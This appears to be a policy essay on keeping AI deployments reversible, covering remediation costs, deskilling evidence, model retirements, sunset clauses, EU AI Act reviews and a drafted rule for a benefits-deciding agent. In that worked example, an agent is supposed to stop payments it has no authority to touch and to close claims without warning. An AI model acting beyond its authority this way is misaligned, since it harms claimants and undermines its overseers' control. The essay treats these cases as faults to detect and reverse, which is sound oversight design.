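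A government that admitted an honest mistake early would spend less than this, since much of the delay and compensation came from defending an unlawful scheme. But it would still have to find the people affected, decide their cases again and pay them. The 2026 settlement allows up to A$60 million for administration, about an eighth of what it sets aside as compensation.

Refunds also could not undo all the harm. The settlement includes relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death connected with one of the debts, and Beach wrote that no amount of money could adequately compensate for the suffering.

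Deployers can make decisions easier to correct by recording the data the system used for each one, the version that was running and what a human changed. They also need to keep these records long enough. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. That may be enough to catch an attacker, but it would be too short for a case like the one before the Australian court, which involved debts up to 11 years old.

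Copies of the data also make a deployment harder to undo. Suppose a benefits office's system wrongly flags a claimant for suspected fraud, and the office shares this with the housing department. If the office later corrects only its own records, the claimant may still lose a place on the housing list. The office therefore needs a list of everyone who received the system's outputs and a way to send them corrections.

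Delaying collection can also make errors easier to undo. If an office has not yet collected a mistaken debt, it can cancel it by letter, but after collection it has to trace the payment and refund it. The office could wait to collect any debt calculated by software until the person has had a chance to appeal, which would limit the damage even from an error nobody had foreseen.

### Skills and staff

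The best-known evidence that professionals may lose skills by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight possible ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI.

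The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall reflects lost skill, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand after the AI was switched off than they did before it arrived.

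The study was observational, so something besides AI may have caused the fall. Including 734 examinations with AI, the centres performed 1,382 in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

A further reason for doubt is that doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the first. If the tool helps, as many trials have found, then either the doctors' skill fell by more than the tool could make up for, or conditions changed for every examination. The study cannot distinguish these explanations. It also covered only 19 experienced doctors and did not test whether their detection rate recovered after a period without AI.

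Even so, the finding casts doubt on plans to preserve a skill through occasional practice. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period. If AI caused the decline, one manual day a month is unlikely to be enough. Having some staff who never use the system may be safer, though the study did not test this either.

An experienced doctor who has become careless may recover quickly, but one who trained with AI from the start may never have learned to work without it. A hospital that also stops hiring for the old job can lose the ability to undo the deployment, even if no individual has become less skilled. A deployer should therefore track both how well its staff work without the AI and how many of them can still do so.

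### The habits of users

OpenAI needed about a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but retiring the model from ChatGPT took two attempts over six months. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they missed its warmth. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

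On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did so despite further protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the remaining attachment, because most users had no paid subscription and so could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. For every 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people.

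The second attempt to retire GPT-4o probably went better because users had spent six months getting used to other models, and OpenAI had worked on making the newer ones warmer. A deployer retiring a system for commercial reasons can do the same. It can't wait six months if the system is dangerous, and public pressure could then lead it to bring the system back, especially if users like the fault, as some may have liked GPT-4o's flattery.

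Habits can also change quickly at work, as METR found when many software developers would not give up AI for its second trial. In public services, the institution may come to rely on AI as much as its users do. If a benefits office takes all applications through a chatbot and closes its phone line, claimants will have no way to apply when the office switches the chatbot off. If it keeps the phone line but few people know the number, the result may be almost as bad. The office should keep another route open, advertise it, and check how many people can complete an application that way.

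### Duties to correct, withdraw and recall

Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. In the Act, withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from deployers or putting it out of use. If the system also poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

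Other articles fill some gaps. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system poses such a risk. Under Article 79, national authorities can order a correction, withdrawal or recall, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Like the Act's monitoring duties, these provisions depend on the start date of the high-risk rules.

These duties deal mainly with the software. A provider could comply with Article 20 by disabling a benefits system overnight, and the article would not require anyone to reopen the claims the system had refused, although other laws might. The Act requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, but the two officials who supervise the software may be unable to take over its work. Article 20 applies when a system breaches the Act or poses a recognised risk, so a system that meets every requirement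 while doctors slowly lose their skills might never trigger it.

The legal duty is the same for open weights as for a hosted model, but in practice the provider could only stop offering downloads and ask people to delete their copies.

### Rehearsing a withdrawal

A deployer can sincerely promise to restore the old arrangement and discover in an emergency that it can't. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth began sending millions of unwanted orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff tried to fix this by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made those send unwanted orders too. Knight lost more than $460 million on about 45 minutes of trading. Its staff had gone back to the previous version, as many contingency plans recommend,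 without knowing what that version would do.

A duty to be able to reverse a deployment does little good without a rehearsal, because the deployer can't otherwise tell whether its plan works until there is a real emergency. A benefits office could rehearse by switching its software off in one branch for a week, with little warning, and having officials decide the claims. It would learn how long they took to start, how many claims they got through and how often they were wrong. It could also pick 200 old decisions at random and try to find the people concerned, reopen their cases and correct any copies of the data.

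The results would let the office work out how long it could operate without the software. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims a day and its remaining officials can decide 300. After ten working days, 7,000 claims are waiting. If the office then repairs its software and can handle 1,200 claims a day, it needs another 35 working days to clear the backlog. A two-week failure would delay claims for about nine weeks. The office might reasonably keep more officials, or agree in advance which claims to decide first.

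Rehearsals will make some real claimants wait longer, which is a good reason to begin with one branch and exempt urgent cases. The office should also repeat the rehearsal after staff leave or the software changes, because a success two years ago is weak evidence of what its current staff and systems can do.

### The cost of keeping an alternative

Deployers can object that a reversibility requirement forces them to run and pay for two systems. This objection is serious because they often bought the software to save money. Suppose an office spends 100 a month on officials, and the software that replaces them costs 20. Running both in full would cost 120, which is more than the office spent before, so few offices would adopt the software on those terms.

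But the office could keep a much smaller reserve. If officials decide 10% of claims and the software decides the rest, the monthly cost is 10 + 18 = 28. That is 8 more than using the software alone, but the office still keeps 90% of the saving. If the office chooses the officials' claims by lot, those claims also provide the comparison group that monitoring needs, and the officials practise on real cases without the software.

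A staff reserve of 10% can't take over all the work at once, but it could handle urgent claims and train returning or temporary staff, which is much better than having nobody who knows the job. A rule's restoration time should reflect this, perhaps by allowing two days for urgent claims and three months for the full service.

The reserve is worth its price if a withdrawal is likely enough. It costs an extra 8 a month, or 96 a year. If an unprepared withdrawal would cost the office and its claimants 1,200 more than a prepared one, the reserve pays for itself when the chance of a withdrawal is above 8% a year. A deployer with unreliable forecasts won't know that chance, but it can more easily estimate the cost of an unprepared withdrawal, particularly after a rehearsal. The higher that cost, the smaller the chance needed to justify a reserve.

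Several offices could reduce the cost further by sharing a reserve if their systems fail at different times. This would not work if they all depend on one supplier, since every customer can lose a model at once, as happened with Fable 5. A second supplier's model is another cheap alternative and would have helped in June 2026 if the customer had already tested it. It offers less protection against a fault that both models share, or against the loss of staff who can work without either.

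For some uses, paying for a reserve would be wasteful. If a tool that drafts a ministry's internal newsletters stops working, people can wait. In other cases, the old system was unsafe. A hospital that replaces version 1 of the Epic sepsis model with version 2 should not have to keep version 1 ready, because it missed so many cases. The hospital still needs another safe way to look for sepsis, such as a checklist that nurses already know how to use.

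## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews: what happened when they fell due

A deployer that has kept some officials in reserve can switch its software off, but someone still has to decide whether it should. A sunset clause is meant to force that decision by a fixed date. Legislatures and regulators have set such deadlines for occupational licences, surveillance powers and pesticides, but often extended the deadlines when they arrived.

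### Laws with an end date

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), a mainly theoretical article, argues that end dates suit newly recognised risks because a legislature can act on the little it knows and decide again once it knows more. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply to a limited group or area for a limited time so that officials can evaluate them before extending them. Evaluators can compare people covered by an experimental law with people outside it, but for a national law with an end date they usually have to compare the years before it with the years after.

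Legislatures use end dates for such different purposes that a single renewal rate would mean little. Occupational licensing is the closest precedent for an expiring rule, because anyone may do the work if the licensing law lapses. Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. Many later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years of a state ceasing to license an occupation (*The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, 2015).

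Colorado's licensing of funeral directors was one of the few restrictions that did lapse. It ended in 1983, and the state restored it in 2024 after investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at one funeral business. Licensing might not have prevented this, but when a licensing board closes, the state also loses the office that inspected businesses and received complaints. An expiring AI rule could have the same effect if the duty to monitor ended along with the restriction.

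The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines expired in September 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. In an evaluation for the Justice Department that year, Christopher Koper and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the ban's effect on gun crime, mainly because the law had let people keep and trade the millions of weapons and magazines already in circulation. The ban therefore lapsed by default before there was enough evidence to judge it. A rule on AI that exempted every system already in use could easily reach its end date with too little evidence for the same reason.

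Texas has had more success. Its legislature reviews most state agencies about every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature votes to keep it. A permanent commission with its own staff studies each agency, holds hearings and recommends changes, which usually go into the bill that renews the agency. Texas has abolished dozens of agencies since 1977, often moving their work elsewhere, but it usually renews an agency with amendments.

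An end date on something people depend on can also give leverage to whichever politician is most willing to let it expire. In 2017, the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Nobody involved thought Texas should stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor had wanted other bills passed first, including one on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board open.

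### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and put an end date on 16 of its surveillance provisions. The government would lose these powers unless Congress renewed them. In 2004, Congress added another power with the same end date.

| End date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2005 | Extended the provisions twice for a few weeks, then made 14 of the original 16 permanent and renewed the rest until the end of 2009 |
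| December 31, 2009 | Extended the remaining three powers for two months, then for a year |
| February 28, 2011 | Extended them for three months, then for four years |
| June 1, 2015 | Let them lapse, then restored them a day later with new limits |
| December 15, 2019 | Extended them for three months |
| March 15, 2020 | Let them lapse |

The early renewals changed little about how the government used the powers that remained temporary. Many members of Congress voted on renewal in 2011 without knowing that the government was using one of these powers to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, so the vote could not serve as a review of that programme.

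The 2015 renewal was different because Edward Snowden had revealed the programme two years earlier. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined the programme and reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised the bulk collection, and Congress ended it the next month.

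The sunset clause deserves only part of the credit, since the leak supplied the evidence and Congress could have changed the law at any time. But as the expiry date approached, supporters of the programme also needed a majority, because they could not keep what they had simply by blocking a bill.

### Pesticide approvals in the European Union

On paper, EU approval of the active substance in a pesticide expires and is reviewed before it can be renewed. The first approval normally lasts up to ten years, and a renewal can last up to 15. The manufacturer has to apply for renewal at least three years before the approval expires. One member state assesses the evidence, the European Food Safety Authority reviews the assessment, and the European Commission and member states decide whether to renew the approval.

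The reviews are often late. If the delay is beyond the manufacturer's control, Article 17 of the pesticides regulation requires the Commission to extend the approval for long enough to finish the review. This is fair to the manufacturer, which should not lose its product because officials are slow. But it also means that the approval continues while the review is unfinished, which is when an expiry date would matter most.

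The EU's first approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in June 2012. After several extensions, the EU renewed it for five years in December 2017, extended it for another year when the next assessment ran late, and renewed it for ten years in 2023. Extensions kept glyphosate on the market for about six and a half of the eleven and a half years between June 2012 and December 2023.

The extensions may have done little harm in glyphosate's case, since the EU eventually renewed its approval. The outcome was worse with the insecticide chlorpyrifos. Its approval began in July 2006 and was due to end in June 2016, but the EU extended it three times. In August 2019, the European Food Safety Authority said it could not set any safe level of exposure, citing possible damage to DNA and to children's developing brains. The ten-year approval ended in January 2020, after more than 13 and a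 half years. When the Commission granted the extensions, it could not know whether chlorpyrifos would qualify for renewal, as glyphosate did, because the review was meant to determine that.

In February 2025, the EU's General Court ruled in three cases brought by environmental groups that the Commission may extend approvals only in exceptional cases, and must check whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay. This removes a manufacturer's reward for submitting poor data late, but does much less about delays caused by understaffed national agencies.

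Utah's permission for Doctronic to renew prescriptions also expires, after 12 months. If it ends before doctors have finished the reviews, Utah will face the same choice as the Commission, and will have to stop the service or extend it without knowing whether it is safe.

### Reviews that leave the rule in force

Regulators can also schedule a review without letting anything expire. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed US environmental, health and safety regulation for programmes that had committed to revising their rules and had also taken steps to produce the knowledge they would need. They found few. Many laws call for a review, but far fewer fund the work of gathering evidence for it.

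The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. In 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2024, the agency changed its standards for the small particles that lodge in the lungs. In 1997, it limited the finest particles to an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It lowered this limit to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. In November 2025, under a new administration, the agency asked a court to strike down the 2024 change.

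The EPA has repeatedly missed its five-year deadline for reviewing air quality standards, and the old limit stays in force until the review is finished. But outsiders can sue to enforce the deadline. The American Lung Association did so in the 1990s, and a court set the timetable that led to the 1997 standard for fine particles.

The research behind that standard was controversial because outsiders could not examine the data. The Health Effects Institute, which the agency and car makers fund jointly, reanalysed the two main studies and largely confirmed their findings in 2000. The joint funding made the result harder for companies to dismiss.

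An administration can still weaken a review without changing the law, and a named evaluator is of limited use if the body under review can dismiss it. In 2018, the US Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the panel of specialists that had been helping its scientific committee assess particle pollution. Members of the panel met anyway and recommended stricter limits, but in 2020 the agency kept the existing ones.

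Broader reviews of existing rules have had uneven results. Frazier recounts in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that nine US agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies up to 2014 found that the agencies had revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time.

Frazier infers that legislators probably get a lot wrong too. The 90% figure may be too high, since agencies could choose to review rules they already wanted to change, and clarifying a sentence counts the same as repealing a rule. The Government Accountability Office studied the earlier reviews and found that mandatory ones most often led to no change. Voluntary reviews led to action more often, so a legal duty to review will produce a report but may not lead to many changes in the rules.

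### Adaptive regulation as the default

In a 2019 working paper on adaptive regulation, Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener distinguish reviews in which officials decide whether to change a rule from rules that adjust automatically when a measure crosses a set value. A stop condition is automatic. It is faster and harder to evade than a review, but it can respond only to what someone thought to measure.

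The paper *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (September 2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, mainly because regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing. Both reasons apply to AI.

The paper also identifies two features of emerging technologies that make periodic review less adequate. One is that outcomes may be extreme, so the paper recommends specifying the extremes and planning for such scenarios in advance. A review every four years is little help with a catastrophe in year two. The other is that companies and users react to a rule, such as by evading it or campaigning against it, so the paper advises regulators to prepare to cope with a risk as well as to prevent it.

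### Eight European digital laws

How far have legislators followed such advice? Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, examined the texts of eight EU laws on digital technology adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act. He used 14 criteria in four groups:

- monitoring, such as whether regulators must collect data on a law's effects and whether a computer can read it
- triggers, such as whether the law sets review dates and defines what should prompt a change
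- means of change, such as which parts the Commission can alter without new legislation
- learning, such as which body proposes changes and who can start a revision.

Most of the laws provide reasonably well for data collection and review dates. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), a shorter account of the research, reports that about 75% of them require some data on their effects. Nearly all schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. But only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires anything like real-time monitoring. Six of the eight laws use phrases such as "where appropriate" that let the Commission decide whether a review should lead to any action. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act, on semiconductors, define indicators to guide a revision.

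In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. National regulators, who are likely to see problems first, can only advise it. This is partly because the EU's treaties give the Commission a near-monopoly on proposing legislation. Lawmakers could still let others force it to review a law. Schrepel suggests giving that power to member states that together represent at least 35% of the EU's population. He would also require each review either to propose specific changes or to justify leaving the law alone.

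The study scores the text of the laws, so it can't show whether a law with a high score is revised sooner or better than one with a low score. Schrepel acknowledges that even with good monitoring, regulators can count the harms and costs they know about but not the products that the rules kept anyone from building. He suggests comparing countries with different rules and asking investors about projects they abandoned.

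### Article 112 of the AI Act

The AI Act has one of the more elaborate review schemes in the study. Under Article 112, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and must evaluate broader matters, including governance and enforcement, every four years. The indicators for the four-year evaluations include the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose, the state of technical standards and the number of small companies entering the market.

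These indicators mostly measure how the law is administered. A regulator could report well-funded authorities, finished standards and many new companies without knowing whether benefits software wrongly refuses fewer people. Article 112 also requires the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to develop a method for evaluating risk, and it lists new technology and effects on health, safety and rights as grounds for revising the Act. But the Commission decides whether those grounds call for a proposal.

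*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) traces how evidence is supposed to reach the European Commission. Companies and public bodies that build or use AI generate the evidence, national authorities and EU bodies collect and combine it, and the Commission acts on it. The paper finds no clearly defined technical basis for passing information up this chain at scale. For example, if two hospitals measure a model's errors in different ways, no authority can combine their results.

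They propose standardised test environments that would produce comparable data on qualities such as accuracy, robustness and bias. These tests would help with the faults they can reveal, but not with slow effects on professions and institutions.

### The AI Act's first revision

The Act's first major revision had little to do with its scheduled reviews. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, a delay of 16 months, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The EU published the regulation on July 24, nine days before the duties for listed uses had been due to start.

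The official reason for the delay was that companies could not reasonably comply yet. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, after the delay had become law, and the others were still in development. If those standards are late again, legislators will face the same decision in 2027.

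Companies had asked for a postponement, according to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues. There is a case for one, since a company that has to guess what a vague duty requires may spend a lot and still get it wrong. But companies also help to write the technical standards, so some of those who gain from a delay can influence whether the standards are finished on time. This does not show that anyone stalled deliberately.

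The revision is partly evidence against Schrepel. He argues that the EU could adapt the Act to ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, only because the law was still a draft, and that its structure would otherwise have been fixed. Yet the EU amended the finished Act less than eight months after the Commission proposed the changes, so an approaching deadline can evidently produce a fast revision. However, moving two dates is much easier than redesigning a law, and the 2026 changes left the Act's basic structure in place.

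The legislators also had evidence mainly about the burdens of the rules. Companies could describe the cost of preparing for them, but nobody could measure how much harm the high-risk duties prevented, because those duties had never applied. This will tend to happen whenever legislators review a rule before it takes effect.

Postponing the duties for high-risk systems has effects that last beyond the new start dates. The European Union's amendment lets a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design stays unchanged. A delay gives companies longer to bring systems under this exemption. The Act as adopted in 2024 limits the exemption in public services by requiring systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030.

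The delay also leaves less for the scheduled reviews to examine. Article 112, as adopted, set the first of the four-yearly evaluations for August 2, 2028. The duties for hiring and benefits systems will have applied for eight months by then, and those for AI in medical devices will start that day.

Some of the other changes responded to experience. The EU banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The regulation mentions the annual review of banned practices but gives the spread of these tools as the reason for the new bans, so the review may not have prompted them. The EU also softened a duty to train staff. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

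Another amendment may make later reviews harder. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for companies' plans for monitoring their systems after release. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Companies can fit their monitoring to their own products, but regulators will find it harder to compare the results.

People who wanted looser rules were also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU postponed both the duties and the argument about what they should be.

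### Who loses when a review is late

The reviews that changed something had a named evaluator with some independence, such as the Texas commission's staff or the oversight board that examined the phone records. They also had usable evidence when the decision came. The air-quality reviews could draw on studies that had followed people for years, whereas the evaluators of the weapons ban ran out of time. Frazier proposes that university law centres act as independent evaluators of AI laws, using criteria that legislators set in advance. This could work if someone gives the centres data from hospitals and benefits offices, which they can't collect on their own.

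What happens if the review is late matters at least as much:

| Review | Who can cause a delay | What happens meanwhile | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU pesticide approval | National assessors, EU bodies, sometimes the manufacturer | Product stays on sale | People exposed to it |
| US air-quality limit | Environmental Protection Agency | Old limit stays | People breathing the air |
| PATRIOT Act powers | Congress | Powers lapse | Investigators |
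| Texas agency | Legislature | Agency closes | Staff and the people it serves |
| AI Act standards | Standards bodies | EU postponed the duties | People subject to AI decisions |

When a review is late, the default outcome works best if it penalizes whoever can end the delay. If a pesticide's approval expired whenever the manufacturer submitted its data late, the manufacturer would hurry. If the approval also expired whenever a national agency was late, the manufacturer would suffer for something it could not control, and officials would be under heavy pressure to grant extensions. Delays by the regulator therefore need a different remedy, such as the court deadlines that have sped up air-quality reviews.

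Suppose a supplier earns €2 million a month from a system that would fail its review. Delaying the review by a year would earn the supplier up to €24 million, so a €1 million fine for late data would hardly deter it. A ban on adding customers until the data arrive would deter it more. The ban would also spare existing customers the sudden loss of service that makes a complete shutdown so hard to carry out.

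The Texas case shows the risk of defaults that mainly hurt bystanders. When legislators failed to renew the medical board, they put other people's licences at risk. An expiring permission for a benefits system would have the same weakness if claimants had no other way to apply, because the supplier and the ministry could both cite the harm to claimants as a reason to extend it without a review.

### Uncertainty and lobbying

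The main argument against end dates is that people can't plan around them. The United States let its tax credit for wind power lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and new installations fell by more than 70% in the year after each lapse. The loss of the subsidy caused part of each drop, but developers had also rushed to finish projects before each deadline.

The effect on AI could be similar. Suppose a hospital pays 100 to install a system that saves it 25 a year for five years. With a five-year permission, it gets back 125. With a three-year permission, it is sure of only 75 and gets another 50 if the regulator renews, so it can expect to come out ahead only if the chance of renewal is above 50%. A hospital that put the chance at 40% would turn down a system that was worth having. Some hesitation is useful if the hospital is right that the system will probably fail its review, but the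 loss is greater when the hospital is uncertain only because nobody has told it what the review will examine.

Repeated deadlines also bring repeated lobbying. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Rebecca Kysar's *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) argues that expiring tax provisions let politicians collect support from the same interest groups again and again. People harmed by an AI system seldom have a lobbyist at even one renewal. Frazier, who favours sunset clauses, concedes that legislators may use the promise of a later review to win over opponents and then make the law permanent after a poor evaluation.

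Schrepel replies that legal certainty does not require rules to stay the same. Companies need to know when, why and how a rule may change. He answers the objection that small firms can't keep up with changes by arguing that obsolete rules cost these firms money too, that lawmakers can exempt small firms or simplify their duties, and that a review can loosen a rule as well as tighten it.

That is persuasive for a review with a published date and criteria, but much less so for one the Commission may or may not act on. Rules without an end date can also be unpredictable. The AI Act's high-risk duties were never due to expire, yet companies that had spent two years preparing for August 2026 saw the date change nine days beforehand.

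## Drafting the rule: a worked example and its objections

The example rule below is for an invented deployment. A public agency wants an AI agent (software that can carry out multi-step tasks by itself) to decide benefit claims from 400,000 people a year. Officials currently decide about 1,600 claims each working day and get 5% of them wrong. The agency says in its impact statement that it cannot predict how the agent will affect claimants.

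*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for public bodies in this position. It sorts uses partly by whether errors are reversible, sets triggers in advance that automatically restrict or suspend use, and schedules a review every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework and leaves the numbers to each institution. The numbers in this draft are also untested, and another agency might reasonably choose different ones.

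### The clauses

> Clause 1. The agent may decide 3,000 claims in January, 7,000 in March, 20,000 in May and June, and 60,000 from September to December. In January, an official must approve each action before it takes effect. If anyone changes the agent, it starts again at the first stage.

To set the stage sizes, the agency has to choose the rarest harm it wants to catch before most claimants are exposed. Suppose it worries that the agent will stop a payment it has no authority to touch, such as the disability benefit of someone who only asked for help with rent. Officials almost never do this. At full scale, a rate of one in 10,000 would affect 40 people a year. By the rule of three, the agency needs 30,000 decisions without this error to rule out a higher rate, and the first three stages together include that many decisions.

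Going straight to 30,000 would expose too many people if the rate were much higher. The draft therefore limits each stage by what the earlier ones have ruled out:

| Stage | Claims | Highest rate not ruled out beforehand | Payments wrongly stopped at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,000 | Unknown | None, if officials catch every attempt |
| March | 7,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| May and June | 20,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 6 |
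| September to December | 60,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 |

An attempt in January counts as a case even if an official blocks it. In the months between stages, the agency checks for missing payments. Officials decide every claim during that time, so they stay in practice.

The last sentence of the clause is burdensome because suppliers update their models often. But a clean record applies to only one version, so the agency should negotiate a fixed version before signing the contract.

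> Clause 2. A lottery determines which claims go to the agent. In each stage, experienced officials re-decide 1,100 claims decided by the agent and 1,100 decided by other officials, without knowing who decided each claim first.

Officials make mistakes too, so the agency needs to know whether the agent makes more. The lottery stops anyone from giving the agent the easy claims. The agency has to use the second decisions to count wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, or an agent could score perfectly by approving everybody. Four stages require 8,800 second decisions, about 2% of the year's claims.

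> Clause 3. The agent stops taking claims if:
>
> - it tries to stop two payments without authority (after one attempt, it may continue but not expand);
> - its error rate in a stage is more than two percentage points above the officials';
> - its claimants do clearly worse than the officials' on any of 20 outcomes the agency already records; or
> - five people report the same unexpected problem.

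With the limit at two attempts, the draft rule would have about an 80% chance of stopping an agent within its first 30,000 decisions if the agent's true rate of attempts were one in 10,000, and only about a 4% chance if the rate were one in 100,000. For ordinary mistakes, an agent as accurate as the officials would fail a stage by bad luck about one time in 60, while one that got 8% of claims wrong would fail about five times in six.

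The third condition is meant to catch harms that nobody listed. The 20 outcomes could include complaints, closed claims and requests for emergency loans, and nobody has to predict which of them will get worse, or why. An outside body compares the two groups on every outcome each week, making about 680 comparisons in the 34 weeks when the agent is working. With that many comparisons, "clearly worse" has to mean a gap that chance would produce only once in 10,000 comparisons. A harmless agent would then have at most about a 7% chance of a false alarm over the year. The condition still misses any harm that nobody records or reports.

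> Clause 4. The outside body receives the agency's raw records every day. If a day's records are missing, the agent takes no new claims until they arrive. Only the outside body can restart the agent after a stop.

The agency bought the agent to save money, so it should not be the only judge of the results. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors they select. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But an auditor that a company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient. A national audit office with its own budget would be a better choice for the benefits agency.

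> Clause 5. The agency must be able, without the agent, to decide urgent claims within two working days and all new claims within ten. It must rehearse this in one region before March and again before September. Before the first renewal, it may not dismiss the officials who decide claims. These officials must always decide at least 10% of claims.

The rehearsal has to cover software, past decisions and data, staff, and the ways people apply, since any of these can delay a return. Under this clause, the agency saves little on staff in the first year. The draft treats that as a necessary part of deploying a system whose effects nobody can predict.

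> Clause 6. The permission ends on December 31 unless the outside body renews it in a published decision. The evidence must rule out an error rate two percentage points above the officials' and a rate of wrongly stopped payments above one in 10,000. If the body has not decided by then, the agent may continue at its current size for 60 days.

By December, the body can pool 4,400 second decisions from each group. An agent as accurate as the officials would pass the test on errors about 99% of the time, and one two points less accurate would pass about 2.5% of the time. The margin is a political choice, because two points means 8,000 more wrong decisions a year. A one-point margin would need about four times as many second decisions.

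The 60 days protect the agency from a delay it did not cause. They also keep the temporary extension from becoming permanent, as some European pesticide extensions in effect did. If the permission ends, officials take over the claims, so nobody can force a renewal by warning that claimants would be abandoned.

### A failure in March

Suppose the agent and the officials both close a claim if the claimant hasn't sent a missing document within seven days. The officials always phone before closing a claim, but nobody has written this down. In January the officials approve every action the agent takes and phone claimants out of habit, so the first stage looks fine. In March the agent starts closing claims without a phone call.

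| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes 350 claims and asks 70 people for a document |
| 6 | The agent closes 21 of the first day's claims, where officials would have closed about seven |
| 8 | A charity reports two clients whose claims closed without warning, which is short of the five reports needed for a stop |
| 10 | The weekly comparison covers the first five days' claims. The agent has closed 105 of 1,750 (6%), and officials have closed 125 of 6,250 (2%). The agent stops taking claims |
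| 11 | Officials take all new claims, urgent ones first. They start phoning the 105 people and up to 350 others who still have time to reply |
| 13 | Officials have reopened all 105 claims and corrected the copies that other departments hold |
| 15 | Staff have returned from other work. The agency is at most 955 claims behind, including 500 new claims it could not decide that week |
| 17 | The outside body publishes the cause |
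| 25 | By deciding 100 more claims a day than arrive, officials have cleared the backlog |

About 70 people wrongly lost their claims, for roughly a week at most. If the agency had given the agent all its claims in January, the same fault would have closed about 16,000 extra claims in a year. The agency might have recorded those claimants in its own figures as people who had lost interest.

The second decisions in clause 2 would not have exposed this fault, because the agent followed the written procedure and an official reading the file would have agreed with it. The lottery exposed it by creating two similar groups of claimants.

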